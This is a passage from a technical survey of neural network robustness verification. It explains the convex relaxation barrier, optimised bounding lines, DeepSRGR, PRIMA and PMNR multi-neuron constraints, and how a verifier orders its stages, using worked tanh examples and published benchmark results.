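Adding more tangents to the LP brings its bound closer to the one obtained by using the convex hull of each neuron's curve, which is the tightest convex relaxation of a single neuron. For tanh, finitely many lines can't match the curved parts of the hull's boundary exactly, but enough tangents come as close as needed.

Using the whole hull for both neurons of the example gives h ≤ 3.206, while the true maximum is 3.194. The relaxed problem reaches its maximum at y2 = 0.539, where the hull allows z2 = 0.513 but tanh(y2) is 0.492. Every valid upper line lies on or above the hull, so adding more lines can't remove this error.

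*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this limit applies to every verifier that replaces each activation separately with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound, including Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly. For given pre-activation ranges, none of these methods can produce a better bound than the relaxation with convex hulls.

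They also proved that a second approach, Lagrangian duality, has the same limit. A dual method drops the equations that connect the variables and adds their violations, each weighted by a multiplier, to the objective. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, and the method searches for the ones that give the best bound. A dual method can keep the exact tanh curve instead of a relaxation, but this doesn't improve the best bound. Once the multipliers are fixed, the method only has to maximise a linear function over each neuron's curve, and a linear function has the same maximum over a curve as over its convex hull. The best multipliers therefore give exactly the bound from the hull relaxation. The theorem covers sigmoid and tanh as well as ReLU.

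The experiments used only ReLU networks and measured how much improvement the barrier allows. For ReLU, three lines describe the hull exactly, so an LP can reach the limit. Salman and colleagues solved LPs for all the hidden ranges and then for the output, which they call LP-ALL. They ran it on a 1,000-node cluster, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. For comparison, LP-GREEDY, a method by Wong and Kolter, amounts to a backward pass with lines chosen in advance.

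They measured the robust error, the share of test images whose label some allowed change can make wrong. An attack that finds such changes gives a lower bound on this share, and a verifier gives an upper bound. They also ran an exact solver with a limit of one hour, which sometimes ran out of time and left a range. These are some of the results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

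| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first row, LP-ALL lowers the upper bound by about 10 percentage points, but the true error is at least another 17 points lower. This gap comes from relaxing each neuron separately, and choosing better lines cannot remove it. The gap is much smaller in the third row, where training had adapted the network to this kind of relaxation.

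Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii on ten images per data set. For MNIST networks trained normally or on attacked images, the attack found adversarial examples at 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, the factor was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks. Solving LPs instead of using the greedy method changed these factors only slightly. They report no comparable measurement for sigmoid or tanh networks, so the size of the gap there is unknown, although the theorem applies to them.

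A verifier can get past the barrier by using information that the framework leaves out. The ranges l and u bound each pre-activation separately, so they don't capture which values can occur together. Constraints over several neurons can restore some of that information. For ReLU networks, *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier with a tighter relaxation of single neurons. Its fast propagation algorithm proved more than the best possible method within the original framework.

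### LPs and optimised lines

α-CROWN, which adjusts the lines by gradient descent, can reach the same bounds without an LP solver. For h, its best choice is the tangent at 1.461 for z1 and the tangent at 0.770 for z2. A backward pass with these two lines gives 3.206, the same as the full convex hulls. The LP with three upper lines per neuron gave only 3.321, because its list did not include the tangent at 1.461. For S-shaped functions, optimised lines can therefore beat an LP with a short list of lines, even when both use the same ranges.

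For ReLU, the LP has no such disadvantage. A crossing ReLU neuron has two useful lower lines, y and 0, and α-CROWN's lower line α·y is their average with weights α and 1 − α. The best slopes correspond to the weights that an LP solver finds. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the α-CROWN paper, concludes that with the same pre-activation bounds, the best slopes give exactly the LP's optimum. (Its formula for the lower bound has a minimum over the slopes where it should have a maximum.) Gradient descent may stop before reaching that optimum.

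α-CROWN can also pass the LP's optimum, because it can adjust the hidden ranges along with the output bound. In a single LP, l and u are fixed numbers that determine the lines before the solver starts. If the range of z3's pre-activation comes from intervals, the LP has to allow z3 = 0.189 at a pre-activation of 0, where tanh is 0. If α-CROWN narrows the range to [−1.523, 1.523], the limit at that point falls to 0.129.

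α-CROWN beats LPs whose hidden ranges come from a faster and looser method, which is the usual arrangement, but this doesn't break the convex relaxation barrier. Suppose the LPs use full convex hulls and also compute the hidden ranges, as LP-ALL does for ReLU. Both methods then have the same ranges in the first layer. If the LP's ranges are at least as narrow up to some layer, every line that α-CROWN can use there is also valid on the LP's ranges, so the LP's bounds for the next layer are at least as tight. By induction, α-CROWN can match these LPs but never beat them.

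α-CROWN's practical advantage is speed, because backward passes run well on graphics processors and LP solvers generally do not. In 2020, Xu and colleagues replaced most of the LPs in a branch-and-bound verifier with optimised backward passes. On one graphics processor, the resulting verifier ran about 30 times as fast as basic LP-based versions and up to three times as fast as the best complete verifiers of that year.

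### Assuming that the property is false

An LP can also use a constraint that an ordinary backward pass ignores, the assumption that a counterexample exists. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, built this idea into a tool called DeepSRGR, which alternates between DeepPoly and LPs:

1. Run DeepPoly. If it proves that the correct class beats every rival, stop.
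2. For a rival that remains, add the constraint that its score is at least as high as the correct one. If the LP now has no solution, this rival can never win.
3. Otherwise, use LPs to find the smallest and largest value of every input and of every ReLU pre-activation whose sign is still undecided.
4. Run DeepPoly again on the narrower ranges, and repeat from step 2 for up to five rounds.

The set of points that satisfy the constraints in step 2 is called spurious if it contains no real counterexample. The LPs shrink this set until DeepPoly can rule it out or the limit on rounds is reached.

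In an example from the paper, two inputs in [−1, 1] feed the outputs r = max(0, x1 − x2) and s = max(0, x1 + x2 + 2.5), and the property is s − r > 0. DeepPoly's upper line for r is 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1, which gives

s − r ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5.

The minimum of the right side is −0.5, so the proof fails, although the true minimum of s − r is 0.5. Suppose that s − r ≤ 0. Then the right side must also be at most 0, which is possible only if x1 is at most 0 and x2 is at most −0.667. The range of x1 − x2 shrinks from [−2, 2] to [−0.333, 1], and DeepPoly's new upper line for r is 0.75·(x1 − x2) + 0.25. This gives s − r ≥ 0.25, which contradicts the assumption, so the property holds.

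The original ranges were exact in this example, and −0.5 is the best bound any single-neuron relaxation can give with them. DeepSRGR does better here because its new ranges only have to hold for potential counterexamples.

The same idea works for tanh. The LP with CROWN's and DeepPoly's lines gives f ≤ 1.561, which is too high to prove f < 1.55. Adding the constraint f ≥ 1.55 narrows the ranges of both y1 and y2 from [−2, 2] to [0.757, 1.243]. Neither range contains 0 any more, so CROWN's rule permits the tangent at the midpoint, which is 1. A backward pass with this tangent gives f ≤ 1.523, which contradicts the added constraint and so proves f < 1.55.

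Yang and colleagues tested DeepSRGR only on ReLU networks. They chose radii that were difficult for DeepPoly and ran both tools on 50 MNIST images per network:

| Hidden layers | Radius | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved by DeepSRGR | DeepSRGR's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 0.037 | 14 | 35 | 781 s |
| 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 19 | 31 | 1,689 s |
| 6 × 200 | 0.021 | 14 | 25 | 6,178 s |
| 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 25 | 36 | 8,960 s |

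Across the four networks, DeepSRGR proved 127 cases and DeepPoly proved 72. The longest run took more than 17 hours on a server that used up to 96 processes at once. In a separate test with three images on each of seven networks, DeepSRGR's largest certified radius was 10% to 38% larger than DeepPoly's, with the smallest gains on the deepest network.

Some of this improvement comes from DeepSRGR's LPs using both lower lines of each ReLU, where DeepPoly uses one. The experiments don't separate this effect from that of assuming a counterexample. Yang and colleagues ignored rounding errors because LP solvers that account for them were too slow for these networks.

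Running the loop for longer helped very little. With a limit of five rounds, DeepSRGR had failed on 15 images for the smallest of the four networks. It verified two of them when the limit was 20 rounds, and no more when it was 50. In the cases it still could not rule out, the LPs did not settle the sign of any more ReLU inputs after the ninth round.

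## Adding constraints that tie several neurons together

Even when the LP uses the convex hull of each neuron, its bound on h = 3·z1 + z2 is slightly too high. Multi-neuron constraints, linear inequalities that relate the inputs and outputs of several activations, can remove this error. They take much more computation than lines for single neurons, so the methods below build them only for small groups of neurons.

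### What separate relaxations miss

The error is larger if the example network has a skip connection. Suppose that its output is

k = z1 + z2 − 1.2·x1.

The true maximum of k is 0.370, near the input (0.745, 0). A backward pass with CROWN's lines gives k ≤ 0.3982 − 0.0368·x1, and this upper bound is largest at x1 = −1, where it equals 0.435. An LP with the full convex hull of each neuron gives the same maximum.

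The cause is easiest to see at the input (0, 0), where both pre-activations and both outputs are 0. CROWN's upper line has height 0.199 there, so the relaxation allows z1 = z2 = 0.199 and a sum of 0.398. The point at this height is a weighted average of two points on the tanh curve, with weight 0.278 on the point at y = −2 and 0.722 on the point at y = 0.770. Linear constraints have to allow such averages, because if two points satisfy a linear inequality, so does every point between them.

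But the two neurons cannot both reach this average at once. In the example, y1 = −2 occurs only at the input (−1, −1), where y2 is 0, and y2 = −2 occurs only at (−1, 1), where y1 is 0. An average that raises z1 to 0.199 puts weight 0.278 on the input (−1, −1). Since y2 is 0 at that input, and z2 reaches 0.199 only by averaging inputs where y2 is −2 or 0.770, z2 cannot also reach 0.199. Over all averages of actual inputs with y1 = y2 = 0, the largest possible value of z1 + z2 is 0.314.

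The LP already links y1 and y2 through the inputs, but it lacks a link between z1 and z2. The following inequality supplies one:

z1 + z2 ≤ 0.6391·(y1 + y2) + 0.3142.

For a fixed sum y1 + y2, tanh(y1) + tanh(y2) is largest either where y1 = y2 or where y1 and y2 differ by 2, the most the input region allows. In both cases tanh(y1) + tanh(y2) is below the right-hand side, so the inequality holds. The two sides are almost equal at y1 = y2 = 0.694 and at the inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1).

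| Constraints in the LP | Bound on k |
|---|---|
| DeepPoly's lines | 2.704 |
| CROWN's lines | 0.435 |
| Convex hull of each neuron | 0.435 |
| Convex hulls and the joint inequality | 0.371 |
| True maximum | 0.370 |

The LP would be exact for k, h and every other linear function of the inputs and the z values if it used the whole joint convex hull of both neurons. In deeper networks some error remains, because the next layer receives averages that no input produces. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) studies this limit for a class of activation functions that includes sigmoid and tanh. One of its proofs builds a network in which the midpoint between two real computations satisfies the constraints at every layer.

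### How PRIMA builds joint constraints

Computing a joint hull for a whole layer is impractical because the computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir et al., 2019) introduced kPoly, which computes exact hulls for small, mostly separate groups of ReLUs. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk et al., 2022) extended the approach to sigmoid, tanh and other activations. It also replaced the exact hulls with faster approximate ones, which made it possible to use many more groups and let them overlap.

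For each layer, PRIMA works as follows:

1. Sort the neurons by the size of their single-neuron relaxations, divide them into sets, and choose groups of k neurons from each set, usually three or four. Two groups may share neurons up to a fixed limit.
2. Enclose each group's pre-activations in an octahedron. This means bounding every expression that adds, subtracts or leaves out each pre-activation, such as y1 + y2 or y1 − y3. There are 3^k − 1 inequalities, which is 26 for three neurons. A fast verifier such as DeepPoly supplies the bounds.
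3. Split the octahedron into regions in which each activation has tight linear bounds. With two pieces per neuron, there are 2^k regions.
4. Add the neurons' outputs one at a time. For each new output, bound it in every region and join neighbouring regions by an approximate convex hull.
5. Add the inequalities that describe the final shape to the LP, along with those from all the other groups.

The octahedron encodes the link between the pre-activations. In the example network, separate ranges allow y1 = y2 = 2, but the octahedral bound y1 + y2 ≤ 2 rules this out. Together, the eight inequalities describe exactly the diamond of values that y1 and y2 can take.

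Müller and colleagues illustrate the other steps with two ReLUs whose pre-activations fill the same diamond, except that y2 is at most 1.2. They split it at y1 = 0 and y2 = 0. In the half where y1 ≤ 0, they first add z2, which equals y2 in one region and 0 in the other. Joining these two regions gives, among other inequalities,

z2 ≤ 1 + (y1 + y2)/2.

They do the same for y1 ≥ 0, then add z1 to both halves and join them. The result includes the two-neuron constraint

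z1 + z2 ≤ 1 + (y1 + y2)/2.

Checking four cases confirms the inequality. When both neurons are active, it becomes y1 + y2 ≤ 2. When only the first is active, it becomes y1 − y2 ≤ 2, and when only the second is, y2 − y1 ≤ 2. When both are inactive, it becomes y1 + y2 ≥ −2. These are the four sides of the diamond. At y1 = y2 = 0, the joint constraint limits z1 + z2 to 1, while the best separate constraints allow 1 + 0.75 = 1.75.

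### The approximate convex hull

Joining regions is the slow step. A polytope can be described by a list of its corners or a list of inequalities. Joining two polytopes is easy with corners, because you just combine the lists, but the LP needs inequalities, and converting corners to inequalities can take exponential time.

PRIMA instead works with dual shapes, in which corners and inequalities swap roles, so joining two shapes becomes intersecting their duals. To find corners of the intersection, the algorithm takes each pair of corners of the first dual where one lies inside the second dual and the other lies outside. It records the point where the segment between them first crosses the second dual's boundary. It then repeats this with the duals swapped and combines the results.

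This search can miss some corners, which makes the intersection too small. Because duality reverses inclusion, the joined shape is then too large, so the constraints are still sound but looser than necessary. Müller and colleagues prove that the hull is exact in up to three dimensions and that the running time is polynomial. Adding outputs one at a time keeps the early hulls in low dimensions. For two neurons, the first hulls involve y1, y2 and one output, so they are three-dimensional and therefore exact.

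In the 2021 preprint *PRIMA*, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues report that an exact hull algorithm can take minutes for a group of three tanh or sigmoid neurons, while their method takes 10 milliseconds. On a ReLU network, their method was on average 200 times as fast as the exact one and only marginally less precise. *ReLU Hull Approximation* (2024) still describes balancing speed and precision as a challenge, even for ReLU alone.

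### Splits and bounds for sigmoid and tanh

For ReLU, the natural split is at 0, because the function is exactly linear on each side. A ReLU whose input range does not cross 0 needs no joint constraint. An S-shaped function is curved on both sides of any split, so each region needs an upper and a lower line with a gap between them. This gap doubles the number of corners with each output the algorithm adds, which is why exact hulls are so slow to compute for these functions.

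PRIMA uses DeepPoly's rule for the lines in each region. It chooses the split point c to minimise the area of the neuron's relaxation, so c may differ from 0.

For tanh on [−2, 2], the best split is at 0. Left of 0, the upper line is the chord 0.482y and the lower line is 0.0707y − 0.8227. Right of 0, the upper line is 0.0707y + 0.8227 and the lower line is the chord. Joining the two halves gives a relaxation with an area of 3.29, half of the 6.58 between DeepPoly's original lines. The area between CROWN's two lines is smaller still, at 1.59, without any split.

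PRIMA's lines allow z1 = z2 = 0.823 at y1 = y2 = 0, and the joint hull has the same error. The resulting bound on k is 1.645, better than the 2.704 from DeepPoly's lines but much worse than CROWN's 0.435. For this output, better lines for single neurons help more than joint constraints built from loose lines. An implementer can use both, because PRIMA accepts several lines per region and the LP can include CROWN's lines.

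### PRIMA's results on sigmoid and tanh networks

In 2021, Müller and colleagues tested PRIMA on eight normally trained sigmoid and tanh MNIST classifiers, using 100 images per network. They used groups of three neurons, chosen from sets of ten. For the fully connected networks, they also used LPs to tighten the ranges of the hidden neurons. They compared PRIMA only with DeepPoly, and chose radii at which DeepPoly verified fewer than half of the images. The times are averages per image.

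| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Verified by DeepPoly | Verified by PRIMA | PRIMA's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 0.006 | 38 | 61 | 73 s |
| Tanh, 9 × 100 | 0.006 | 18 | 52 | 183 s |
| Tanh, 6 × 200 | 0.002 | 39 | 68 | 170 s |
| Tanh, convolutional | 0.005 | 16 | 30 | 28 s |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 100 | 0.015 | 30 | 53 | 97 s |
| Sigmoid, 9 × 100 | 0.015 | 38 | 56 | 336 s |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 0.012 | 43 | 73 | 267 s |
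| Sigmoid, convolutional | 0.014 | 30 | 51 | 50 s |

DeepPoly needed at most one second per image. The abstract of the published 2022 paper repeats the largest gains, "30%, and 34%" for sigmoid and tanh. These are gains in percentage points. PRIMA verified 73 images instead of 43 on one sigmoid network, and 52 instead of 18 (nearly three times as many) on one tanh network.

Besides using joint constraints, PRIMA differs from the other method in that it solves LPs, splits each curve before bounding it, and refines the hidden ranges of the fully connected networks. It verified 14 and 21 more images on the two convolutional networks, where it did not refine the ranges. The preprint has no tanh or sigmoid results for an LP that relaxes each neuron separately, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the joint constraints.

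For ReLU networks, comparing PRIMA with kPoly is more informative, since both use joint constraints in a linear program. On a network with five layers of 100 neurons, DeepPoly verified about 16% of 1,000 images, kPoly 44% and PRIMA 51%.

PRIMA also ran on a much larger network, a steering-angle predictor with about 107,000 neurons that uses both ReLU and tanh. When every input value could change by up to 2/255, PRIMA's certified range for the steering angle averaged 16.54°, narrower than the 19.63° from a GPU version of DeepPoly.

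These results predate much of the work on optimised lines, and the comparison with DeepPoly does not show how PRIMA would do against α-CROWN on a tanh network.

### Joint constraints for a few chosen neurons

PRIMA builds constraints for groups throughout a layer. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, instead choose two or three neurons in the whole network and relax all the others separately. Their method, PMNR, has four stages:

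1. Run DeepPoly. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Score the neurons and choose a group. For each neuron, divide its range into pieces and compute linear bounds on the output for each piece. The score measures how wide the output range remains when these bounds are combined. PMNR picks the layer with the highest total score and takes the two or three highest-scoring neurons in it.
3. Generate joint inequalities for this group and make each one as tight as possible.
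4. Add the inequalities to LPs that tighten the ranges throughout the network, then repeat from the first stage, up to ten times.

In the third stage, PMNR takes the expression z − s·y for each neuron, where s is the slope of the neuron's upper line. It adds or subtracts these expressions and looks for the smallest number t that bounds the result. It then repeats this with the slopes of the lower lines. Two neurons give four combinations for each set of slopes, three give 20, and four would give 72, so the groups have to stay small.

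To find t, PMNR uses a dual method and improves the multipliers with gradient steps. Shmuel and Katz generalised INVPROP, an earlier method for ReLU, to work with any pair of relaxation lines, including those for sigmoid. PMNR then divides the ranges of the chosen neurons into pieces, computes t for every combination of pieces, and keeps the largest value, which is valid because every real input falls into one of the combinations. A verifier could instead spend the same computing time splitting ranges into cases and verifying each case separately. PMNR uses its cases only to tighten an inequality, so the verifier doesn't have to pursue them afterwards.

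### A small network that needs a joint constraint

Shmuel and Katz demonstrate PMNR on a network with two inputs in [−1, 1], a first layer of absolute values and a second layer of ReLUs:

a1 = |x1 + 1|, a2 = |2·x1 − 3·x2|, a3 = |x2|

y1 = a1 + a2 − a3, z1 = max(0, y1)

y2 = 2 − a1 + a2 − 5·a3, z2 = max(0, y2)

output = 26.1 − z1 − 3·z2

The property is that the output is never negative. (The paper gives the last bias as both 26 and 26.1, and the matrix for y2 has two wrong signs. The formulas here match its worked input, (0.4, −0.6), for which the output is 22.1.)

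The ranges are [0, 2] for a1, [0, 5] for a2 and [0, 1] for a3, so y1 lies in [−1, 7] and y2 in [−5, 7]. DeepPoly's upper lines are

z1 ≤ 0.875·y1 + 0.875 and z2 ≤ 0.583·y2 + 2.917.

Substituting them into the output gives

output ≥ 12.975 + 0.875·a1 − 2.625·a2 + 9.625·a3.

The minimum is −0.15, at a1 = 0, a2 = 5 and a3 = 0, so the proof narrowly fails. The upper bound is 40.1 because the example uses the loose lower lines z1 ≥ y1 and z2 ≥ y2.

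PMNR chooses z1 and z2 and bounds the sum

(z1 − 0.875·y1) + (z2 − 0.583·y2).

Adding the two separate lines limits this sum to 0.875 + 2.917 = 3.792. A tighter limit follows from the four combinations of active and inactive neurons. In each one, the sum is a linear function of a1, a2 and a3, whose maximum over their ranges is easy to compute:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Maximum of the sum |
|---|---|---|
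| active | active | 3.542 |
| active | inactive | 3.042 |
| inactive | active | 0.833 |
| inactive | inactive | 2.625 |

The joint limit is therefore 3.542, which Shmuel and Katz give as 3.54. It is lower than 3.792 because the separate limits are reached at different values of a1. When both neurons are active, the first expression reaches its limit at y1 = 7, which requires a1 = 2, and the second reaches its limit at y2 = 7, which requires a1 = 0.

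The output contains z1 once and z2 three times. Using the joint inequality once and the separate line for z2 twice raises the lower bound from −0.15 to 0.10, which proves the property.

After the LP stage, the output range is [0.1, 26.1]. Lowering the upper bound from 40.1 to 26.1 doesn't require a joint constraint, since z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 already imply that the output is at most 26.1. The true range is [12.1, 26.1], with the minimum at the input (−1, 0), so the lower bound is still far from exact.

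The full method would have generated 12 joint inequalities for this network, while PMNR needed 8. The difference grows in larger networks because the full method generates more inequalities as the number of neurons increases, while PMNR's number stays constant.

### Results in Marabou

Shmuel and Katz built PMNR into Marabou, a verifier that alternates between computing bounds and splitting cases. They used PMNR only for the first round of bounds and kept DeepPoly for all later rounds. For comparison, they also ran a version that generates joint constraints for nearly all neurons, in consecutive groups. They tested 344 queries on MNIST classifiers, with a limit of 235 minutes per run on a dual-core machine. A query counts as solved if Marabou finds a proof or a counterexample.

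| Activations in the network | Queries | DeepPoly | PMNR | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, multiplication and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU, ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

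(Leaky ReLU has a small positive slope below 0 instead of being flat. For the first four networks, the paper's text gives DeepPoly's total as 156, but its table has 174, which agrees with the separate rows and with the overall total of 202.)

PMNR solved 99 more queries than DeepPoly alone, 65 of them on the network with eight layers of leaky ReLUs. Constraining nearly all neurons was usually too slow, but on the network with multiplication and softmax it solved all 36 queries, while PMNR solved 29. It took an average of 6,485 seconds per solved query there, compared with 54 for PMNR.

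The last network in the table has ten hidden layers, three of them sigmoid. PMNR solved 27 of the queries on this network, taking an average of 22 seconds per solved query. DeepPoly and the version with nearly all neurons each solved 18, with averages of 19 and 50 seconds respectively. Shmuel and Katz don't explain why the larger set of constraints solved no more queries than DeepPoly.

When Shmuel and Katz chose PMNR's neurons at random instead of by score, the total number of solved queries fell from 301 to 273. The sigmoid network still had 27, so the score made no difference there, but it raised the count from 10 to 29 on the network with multiplication and softmax. They also ran a related method that tightens ranges with LPs but has no joint constraints. It solved 194 queries in total and 18 on the sigmoid network, so LPs alone do not explain PMNR's improvement. Some of the improvement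 may still come from the lines, which PMNR adjusts before its final LPs.

All 36 sigmoid queries use the same image, the first in the MNIST test set, at four radii from 0.02 to 0.08. The nine additional solved queries are therefore weak evidence about sigmoid networks in general. Shmuel and Katz leave a direct comparison with PRIMA and kPoly to future work.

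## Ordering the stages of a verifier

The methods covered so far range from an interval pass, which takes about as long as a few evaluations of the network, to joint constraints, which can take minutes of processor time per image. A verifier runs them roughly from fastest to slowest and stops when one settles the query. If none does, it uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, bounds each case, and splits any undecided cases again.

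| Stage | The query ends here if | What the next stage receives |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a counterexample | some input violates the specification | the worst input found, with its output |
| Interval pass | the output range proves the specification | a range [l, u] for every neuron |
| Backward pass | the bound proves every inequality | narrower ranges, two lines per neuron, the unproved inequalities, a candidate input |
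| Optimised lines | the improved bound proves the rest | better lines and ranges |
| LPs or joint constraints for chosen neurons | the LP's bound proves the rest | narrower ranges, another candidate input |
| Branch and bound | every case has a proof, or one case contains a counterexample | nothing; on a time-out the answer is "unknown" |

Later stages only need to handle the margins that earlier stages have not proved. If the backward pass proves seven of a ten-class network's nine margins, the optimisation runs only on the other two. The verifier also evaluates the network once at the candidate input, which is the point in the region where the final linear function is worst.

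### When to search first

Suppose a search takes time a and settles a share p of the queries, while a bounding stage takes time b and settles a share q. A search can only refute false claims and a sound bound can only prove true ones, so the two never settle the same query. Searching first takes a + (1 − p)·b on average, and bounding first takes b + (1 − q)·a. Searching first is therefore faster on average when p/a > q/b.

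The share of false claims varies widely between benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 queries in the main track, 1,082 of them by finding a counterexample. On a set of sentence classifiers, 647 of 1,080 claims were false. On a set of networks for database and streaming systems, the tool proved all 194 claims, so any time spent searching for counterexamples there was wasted.

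A different rule applies to two bounding stages, because the tighter one usually proves everything the faster one does. Running the faster stage first saves time if it settles more than a fraction a/b of the queries, where a is the faster stage's running time and b is the tighter stage's. The plain pass easily met this condition in the tanh tests by Kern and colleagues, where it certified 10% of the images in 0.5% of the time that optimisation took.

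### Three queries on the example

The search in the example can use projected gradient steps, which move each input in the direction that increases the output and move it back if it leaves the region. From (0.5, 0.5), where f = z1 + z2 is 0.762, a step of 0.25 in each coordinate leads to (0.75, 0.25), where f is 1.224. The next step reaches (1, 0), where f is 1.523. There x1 is at its limit and the derivative with respect to x2 is 0, so the search stops.

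For the claim **f ≤ 1.7**, the search finds no value above 1.523, and the interval bound of 1.928 is too high to prove the claim. The backward pass with CROWN's lines gives a bound of 1.561, which proves it, so the verifier stops. With DeepPoly's lines the bound would be 1.787, and the verifier would need the next stage.

For **f ≤ 1.55**, the search fails again, and the backward pass now fails by 0.011. Optimising the lines can lower the bound to 1.523. The first gradient step already gives 1.525, so a verifier that checks the bound after every step can stop there.

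For the property **f ≤ 1.5**, the search returns the counterexample (1, 0), so the verifier never computes a bound. Without the search, it would run its bounding stages without proving the property, since no sound upper bound on f can be below 1.523. The candidate input from the backward pass might still be a counterexample, depending on how the verifier chooses x2. The linear function 1.1632·x1 + 0.3982 is largest at x1 = 1 and doesn't depend on x2. If the verifier sets x2 to the middle of its range, it finds the counterexample, but if it sets x2 to 1, f is only 0.964.

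### Splitting a tanh neuron

None of these queries needs branch and bound. A verifier without joint constraints would need it to prove k ≤ 0.4, where k = z1 + z2 − 1.2·x1 is the output with the skip connection. The true maximum of k is 0.370, but no choice of bounding lines gives an upper bound below 0.435.

The verifier splits a neuron by cutting its range [l, u] at a point c and treating [l, c] and [c, u] as separate cases, each with tighter lines. Cutting y1 at 0 gives one case with y1 in [0, 2], where every tangent is a valid upper line and the best bound on k is 0.408. In the other case, with y1 in [−2, 0], the upper line is the chord 0.482·y1 and the bound is still 0.435. This bound comes from the input (−1, −1), where the line for z1 is exact and all the error is in z2.

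Cutting y2 at 0 as well settles the claim:

| Case | Bound on k |
|---|---|
| y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ 0 | 0.370 |
| y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≤ 0 | 0.342 |
| y1 ≤ 0 and y2 ≥ 0 | 0.342 |
| y1 ≤ 0 and y2 ≤ 0 | 0.236 |

The first cut did not lower the overall bound, but the second proved the claim. The joint inequality from the previous section gives a bound of 0.371 without splitting into cases, but a verifier has to find that inequality first.

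As with PRIMA's split points, the best cut for an S-shaped neuron need not be at 0. For tanh on [−1, 3], the smallest-area lines enclose an area of 2.58. Cutting at 0 reduces the total area to 1.30, while cutting at 1 instead, the middle of the range, reduces it to 0.39.

Splitting a tanh neuron's input range never makes the neuron exactly linear. MathWorks, which provides an interface to α,β-CROWN, describes the method as complete only for networks with piecewise-linear activations. On a short range, halving the width reduces the gap between the bounding lines to about a quarter, so repeated splitting can bring the lines as close to the curve as needed. Because some gap always remains, the verifier may never prove a claim whose threshold equals the true maximum.

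### Carrying the split constraint with multipliers

New lines alone don't use all the information in a split. In the case y1 ≤ 0, the true maximum of f is 0.964, at the input (1, −1), but the best bound from a backward pass is 1.247. The bound is loose because concretisation still maximises over the whole box, including inputs where y1 is positive. The chord 0.482·y1 keeps rising at those inputs, although z1 is never above 0 in this case.

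The remedy is a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since y1 ≤ 0, the term −β·y1 is never negative, and adding it to an upper bound keeps the bound valid. With β = 0.411 and the tangent at 2 as the upper line for z2,

f ≤ 0.482·y1 − 0.411·y1 + 0.0707·y2 + 0.8227 ≈ 0.1413·x1 + 0.8227,

which is at most 0.964, the exact maximum.

In *Beta-CROWN* (Wang et al., 2021), each split neuron has a multiplier β, which the backward pass adds to the coefficient on the neuron's pre-activation. Any nonnegative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust the multipliers and the relaxation lines together by gradient steps and stop at any time.

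Multipliers can also detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose the verifier has cut both neurons at 1.5 and reaches the case y1 ≥ 1.5 and y2 ≥ 1.5. No input satisfies both conditions, because y1 + y2 is at most 2. An LP solver would report that the constraints have no solution, but a plain backward pass treats the case like any other. With multipliers, the verifier adds

β·(y1 − 1.5) + β·(y2 − 1.5) = β·(2·x1 − 3),

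which is at most −β. As β grows, the upper bound on f falls without limit, until it is below any threshold.

### ERAN's refinement mode

Two verifiers show how differently these stages can be put together. ETH Zurich's *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)* combines DeepZ, DeepPoly and PRIMA in one program. Its refinement mode, RefinePoly, relies on solvers for everything after the first bounds:

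1. Check that the network classifies the unperturbed image correctly.
2. Run DeepPoly, and stop if it proves the property.
3. For fully connected networks, tighten the ranges of individual neurons with a solver. The recommended limit is 10 seconds per solver call, and the default is one second.
4. Build PRIMA's joint constraints and solve a final LP, with a recommended limit of 100 seconds. For convolutional networks, the final call can instead encode the last one or two layers exactly, with a limit of 250 seconds.
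5. If there is still no proof, search for a counterexample.

The exact encoding in steps 3 and 4 is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. It is exact because a variable that is either 0 or 1 can represent whether a ReLU is active. Tanh has no active and inactive states, so a tanh network can benefit only from the LP version of these steps.

The neuron-by-neuron refinement goes back to *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019), in which Singh and colleagues refined some of DeepZ's ranges with MILPs and others with LPs, using a heuristic to choose the neurons. On a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, their tool took 14 minutes to verify images that a competing method could not finish in several days.

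ERAN's order has two drawbacks. It looks for a counterexample only after running all the solver calls, even when the claim is false. ETH Zurich also warns that results vary with processor speed because the solver works under time limits.

NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, first tests a fixed number of sample inputs, then computes a loose enclosure of the outputs, then a tighter one, and finally an exact one where possible.

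### α,β-CROWN and the move away from LP solvers

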